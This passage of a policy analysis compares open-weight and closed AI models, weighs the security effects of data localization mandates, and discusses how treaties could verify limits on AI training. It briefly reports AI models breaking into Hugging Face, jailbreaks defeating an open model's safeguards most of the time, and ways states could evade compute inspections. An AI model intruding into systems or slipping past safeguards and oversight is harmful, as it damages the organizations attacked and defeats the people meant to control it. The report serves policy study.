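In areas other than hacking, too, the measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests may better indicate how a model handles unfamiliar work.

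| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months |
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
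| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best available | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best available | 8–10 months |

No localization mandate spreads capabilities as fast as putting a model on the internet, which makes it available in every country the same day. A national data center takes years to build. Running the model still requires substantial hardware, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 chips. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, 64 chips cost $150 an hour, or $1.3 million a year. A ministry can afford to buy such a system, and a criminal group can rent one for an afternoon without waiting for its government to build a data center.

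The release of open-weight models with similar abilities also limits the harm from a stolen model. If one will appear in six months, the thief gains a six-month head start. That could be long enough to do great damage with a strong hacking model, so protecting weights is still worthwhile. The theft of unreleased models would matter more, but developers have no reason to send them to customers' data centers.

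Open-weight releases could also stop. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future models, and that in July the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Z.ai temporarily held back GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Nobody can take back copies that people have already downloaded, but those copies would fall further behind newer models each month. Theft and state-funded models would then matter more to the spread of capabilities, as would the mandates that encourage them.

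A mandate that shuts out foreign services mostly slows law-abiding users, because attackers can still use a stolen account to access a closed model or rent machines abroad to run an open-weight one.

### Is wider possession dangerous or protective?

People who worry about wider possession of frontier models argue that a developer can't correct a mistake after releasing a model's weights. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI points out that open release gives up these options permanently, and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's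 protected models. The study was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's evaluators also found that safeguards barely hindered their tests of earlier open-weight models.

The attacks are also becoming cheap. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each that needed only one click from the victim.

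Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models that are as good as the attackers' and under their own control. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies made this case in a joint statement in July, adding that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In June, foreign defenders who relied on Anthropic's best models had lost access to them within hours. Some signatories also have a financial interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that people use to run open-weight models.

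Attackers can misuse closed models too. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using its service. Anthropic would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

Much of this dispute depends on how quickly defenders act. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, stresses how short defenders' head start has become. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, gave trusted organizations access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in a limited release. They used it to find more than 10,000 software flaws before similar models became widely available.

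Suppose defenders get a new closed model six months before attackers get an equally good open-weight one. A software company needs three months to find and fix the flaws in its software. A hospital that installs the updates within two months is protected a month before attackers get their model, while one that takes six months is exposed for three. If a mandate keeps the closed model out of a country, programmers there can't start looking for flaws with an equally good model until attackers can. Foreign software in that country's hospitals may still be safe because its makers had the closed model earlier, but locally written software won't be.

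Wider possession of frontier models can also spread power, but a localization mandate spreads it less than open release does. Anyone with the equipment can use an open-weight model. When a foreign developer installs a closed model in a national data center, control usually goes to the government and its chosen operator. That reduces American companies' power over the country, but where courts are weak, it may increase the rulers' power over everyone else.

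The case for open weights is strongest in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it. It is weaker in biology, because people may wait months for a vaccine against a new pathogen, while a software company can send a fix to all its users in a day. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, so they don't show how long governments have to prepare for the misuse of open-weight models in biology.

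## Does localization help or hinder agreement between states?

A government can do little alone about a dangerous AI model that a company trains in another country. Researchers have therefore proposed international agreements to limit the largest training runs, share safety test results and warn other countries of accidents. Localization could make such agreements harder to reach, because more governments would have something at stake and their security agencies might take charge of the issue. It could also make agreements easier to reach if governments with their own computing feel secure enough to accept limits on it.

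### More governments at the table

If every party must consent to an agreement, each additional party makes failure more likely. If each government independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, two governments would both accept it 81 percent of the time, and ten would all accept it 35 percent of the time. The nine largest cloud companies in one census had AI chips in 33 countries, and the chance that all 33 governments would accept the text would be 3 percent.

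But a limit on frontier training doesn't need the consent of every country with a data center. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects such rules to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These five countries could enforce a limit by refusing to export either, and a country with a cluster of 5,000 chips couldn't block it.

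### The arms-race argument

Under what Frazier calls weak AI sovereignty, a country lets trusted allies control some of the data, computing, talent and energy behind its AI. Under strong sovereignty, it relies on domestic sources alone. He argues that if many countries pursue strong sovereignty, they could start an arms race that none of them wants. Governments begin to treat AI as a security matter and move its development into institutions with security clearances. Military uses get most of the money and attention, and research that once crossed borders stays in closed laboratories. Each country's precautions then look like threats to the others.

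Few countries can take the first step, because no country can produce everything it needs and most sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner. Frazier expects such dependence to become politically unacceptable over time. But so far Canada has responded to the June cut-off by looking for more suppliers, which is closer to weak sovereignty.

Security agencies will plausibly control disconnected clouds, whose staff need clearances, but these agencies have less to do with ordinary mandates. India's central bank, for example, wrote the rule on payment data. Frazier also gives no figures for how much military projects take from civilian ones.

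His evidence that cooperation suffers is the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety and shared rules, but French officials used much of the Paris summit to promote Mistral and attract investors. The summit is a fair example of commercial ambition displacing safety, but France would have had the same ambition without a localization mandate.

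The last step, the race, needs rivals that could plausibly win. Chatham House blames competition between the United States and China for stalling talks on global AI governance, and that competition doesn't depend on where Indonesia stores its data. Localization mandates are more likely to add to mistrust than to start a race, and American restrictions may add more mistrust than the mandates do. Frazier himself describes the Biden administration's caps on chip exports as a turn away from being a reliable supplier, and the June order gave other countries another reason to seek independence.

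Frazier suggests two remedies. The first is for governments to pay a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 percent, into independent funds for civilian AI. A country that spends $2 billion a year on military AI would contribute $100 million, which would support useful work but do little to slow a race. The second is for countries to agree to share AI technology by default, justify any decision to withhold it, and share more with partners that are more open and accept regular inspections. These agreements would do more for safety than the funds, but they require trust between countries, which an arms race destroys.

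### Sharing data about incidents

In 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of government AI safety institutes. Belfield expects these institutes to want to exchange notices of planned training runs, collections of dangerous answers from models, and data on how models work internally.

A ban on data transfers would keep some information about AI failures from crossing borders. Suppose an AI agent in a French hospital starts to alter prescriptions. To warn other countries, officials need to report the model's version, the instructions that led to the failure and the tools the agent used, which they can usually do without identifying a patient. But to find the cause, the developer may need the full logs, which could contain thousands of medical records. The developer's engineers could read the logs in France, or the hospital could remove personal details before sending them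 abroad. Either would take time, and the removed details might include whatever triggered the failure.

Some rules also cover non-personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act is meant to stop foreign governments from obtaining such data from Europe when this would conflict with EU or national law. A treaty on AI incidents would therefore have to make clear that official safety reports are lawful.

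Secrecy is probably a greater obstacle to agreement than localization. Chatham House points out that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their models can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. The EU was slow to learn about OpenAI's accident in July, but not because of a localization rule. Exempting incident reports from localization mandates would remove most of the harm the mandates do here, but companies would still need a duty to report.

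### How national capacity might help

Fewer writers argue that localization helps states agree, and they usually make only part of the case while discussing something else. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey come closest to a full defense when they argue that countries need a frontier model of their own to have a say in how developers train and test such models. Chatham House reports the criticism that European policymakers regulate AI heavily without "skin in the game", because Europe has few frontier developers and makes few chips. It also finds that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology. A government with a domestic alternative could support a strict treaty with less fear that a supplier would punish it.

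But a country with more capacity also gives up more by making a commitment. A country without a large cluster gives up nothing today by accepting a ban on very large training runs. One that has just spent $4 billion on 100,000 chips will want an exemption, so its agreement would be harder to get, although it would also matter more.

Localization is more likely to help a treaty if a country builds a modest fallback than if it tries to reach the frontier. Enough chips to keep hospitals and banks running during a cut-off would make the country less dependent on foreign compute without making it a competitor in frontier training.

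### How inspectors could verify a training limit

If states agreed to require permission for training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need to know where AI chips are and what they are being used for.

States could start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a number and records each sale. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. To check a chip's location, a nearby server could send it a coded question and time the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

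Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A power meter shows that a data center is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. In tests, software that also used data on network traffic and chip activity recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody was trying to disguise the work. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others.

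Better methods would build the check into the chips or the training process. A chip could count its own operations. A developer could also save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training to verify this record.

Inspectors would still have to visit, if only to see whether anyone had tampered with the chips. If an operator had altered 1 percent of them, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, whether the site had 10,000 chips or 100,000.

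Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how soon governments could use them. The table gives those that matter most for a treaty:

| Measure | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Smuggled chips are hard to detect at a border |
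| Location checks by software | Near-term | A state might build equipment to fake the timing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Records that prove how a model was trained | Needs research | Not yet secure or practical for frontier models |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research | Importing countries fear foreign control |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve | Speculative | One government could block a run by not replying |

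Most of the measures a treaty needs are the furthest from ready, though physical inspection is the main exception. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip measures would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari estimates that by 2032 to 2036, chipmaking may have spread to too many countries for a few governments to insist on such features. That leaves little time to spare, although these dates and ratings are one researcher's judgment of the published literature.

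A limit on training also becomes less effective as methods improve. Developers can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, or add new skills to a model with less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it originally. A treaty would therefore also need tests of what models can do.

### When computing is spread over many countries

If ten countries each have a site, inspectors have to check 300 chips at each, or 3,000 in all, because a clean result in one country proves nothing about another. They also need permission from ten governments, which can take a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, was founded in 1957 but didn't settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

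Small sites may escape inspection. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. If the rule covered clusters of more than 50,000 chips, a state could link ten sites of 10,000 chips each and have the computing power of a 100,000-chip cluster without any inspections. Linking distant sites is still difficult but is getting easier. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, and in one project the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Those models are less than 1 percent of the size of Kimi K3, so they don't show that the method works for frontier models. Inspectors could reduce the risk by counting all the chips a country or company controls, instead of the chips at each site.

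How easily states can verify a treaty depends on who owns the data centers as well as how many there are. Amazon could report on its data centers in every country in the same format, but a state-owned operator answers to the government that might be breaking the treaty. Nvidia's sales records would still show how many chips the operator had bought, but not how it used them.

A localization mandate would help inspectors only if it also required operators to register their chips and let inspectors in. Supporters can point out that a national site, much like a nuclear power plant, has a known address, a power connection and a government responsible for it, but commercial data centers such as Amazon's also have addresses and power connections.

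### Objections from countries that import chips

Belfield proposes two institutions modeled on those that govern nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell advanced chips in large numbers only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't buy a large stock and then ignore the rules. The agreement would also prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with weak regulation.

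Importing countries could object that this allows some states to have a technology and denies it to others, an old complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent it. He answers that the agency would also promote access to AI, and that countries now cut off from advanced chips would gain a way to obtain them.

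Ansari raises the more serious objection that off-switches in chips would give the few states that produce chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. The IAEA, by contrast, works by consent and can't shut down a member's reactors remotely. A data center in Abu Dhabi with Emirati owners and staff could stop because an official in Washington refused to renew a license for its chips. Localization doesn't protect against this, and governments that built local computing to escape foreign control would have the most reason to refuse off-switches. Some researchers would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

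### Trade agreements that forbid mandates

Many states have already made binding trade agreements that address localization. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, reports that by September 2025, 44 of the 477 agreements in a University of Lucerne database had rules on localization and 74 had provisions on data flows.

Article 19.12 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bans governments from requiring companies to use local servers. Article 19.11 bans limits on sending business data abroad, with an exception for measures that are necessary for a legitimate public purpose, don't discriminate unfairly and restrict transfers no more than necessary. Rangel and colleagues point out that Article 19.12 has no such exception of its own.

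The CPTPP, a trade pact among Britain and Pacific countries such as Japan, Canada and Vietnam, has two similar clauses, each with an exception for public purposes. Neither agreement's digital trade chapter covers government procurement, so such clauses would largely not apply to rules for public buyers, like the EU's proposed cloud levels. A third pact, the RCEP, whose members include China, lets each country judge its own security needs.

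It is unclear how much protection the exceptions give. Many are based on World Trade Organization (WTO) exceptions, and Rangel and colleagues cite a count in which governments failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use those. Maciel adds that governments often prove that a measure was necessary but fail to show that they applied it without unfair discrimination. A mandate that treats domestic and foreign companies alike may therefore be more likely to qualify than the measures in that count.

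The United States once led the effort to spread these clauses. In 2019 it proposed them in talks on electronic commerce among a group of WTO members, which now numbers over 90. It withdrew its support in October 2023 to leave itself room to regulate technology at home. The text that the organizers completed in 2024 has no rules on data flows or localization, and the United States has reservations even about that version. The United States now discourages other countries' restrictions but keeps the right to impose its own, including under its new deals with Malaysia and Cambodia. This makes a general ban on mandates unlikely.

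In their paper for the South Centre, Rangel and colleagues also argue that USMCA-style clauses could weaken rules that hold AI companies accountable. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with customers' data. A foreign company could call a similar order an illegal restriction on the data it needs for business. Companies might challenge on the same grounds laws that make them share data, or European regulators' orders that Clearview, an American facial recognition company, delete data on people in their countries. WTO judges have read "restriction" to include anything with a limiting effect.

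This danger is real but unproven, since Rangel and colleagues cite no ruling against such an order, and a company would first have to persuade its government to bring the case. An order to delete a model also applies wherever the company keeps it, so it is hard to describe as a rule about cross-border transfers. Still, a cautious government might weaken a law to avoid a dispute. The EU's agreement with New Zealand suggests a solution. It forbids localization requirements that restrict data flows between the two, but lets each side adopt the privacy protections it considers appropriate. A similar exception for AI safety would let states ban localization mandates without giving up oversight of AI.

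### The United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump publicly rejected guardrails, while China courted other countries with open-source AI.

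None of this limits training or lets inspectors in. Chatham House explains that going further is difficult because the United States has little reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods. Chips that count their own operations are years away, but they might partly meet China's objection because they would show how much computing a developer had used without revealing the model.

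The talks between the United States and China weaken the arms-race argument, since the two governments with the most control over their own AI are discussing its risks while they compete. But the talks only slightly support the case for localization. The two countries have something to offer each other because their companies build frontier models, which companies in most countries with localization mandates will never do.

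The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing, so an agreement between them could cover nearly all frontier training, whatever other countries host. Other countries' sites would matter more after an agreement, because developers facing limits at home might move their training abroad. The two governments would then need to bring in the countries with the largest sites, probably starting with the Gulf states, which are planning multi-gigawatt campuses. The United States could refuse to sell chips to any country that stayed out.
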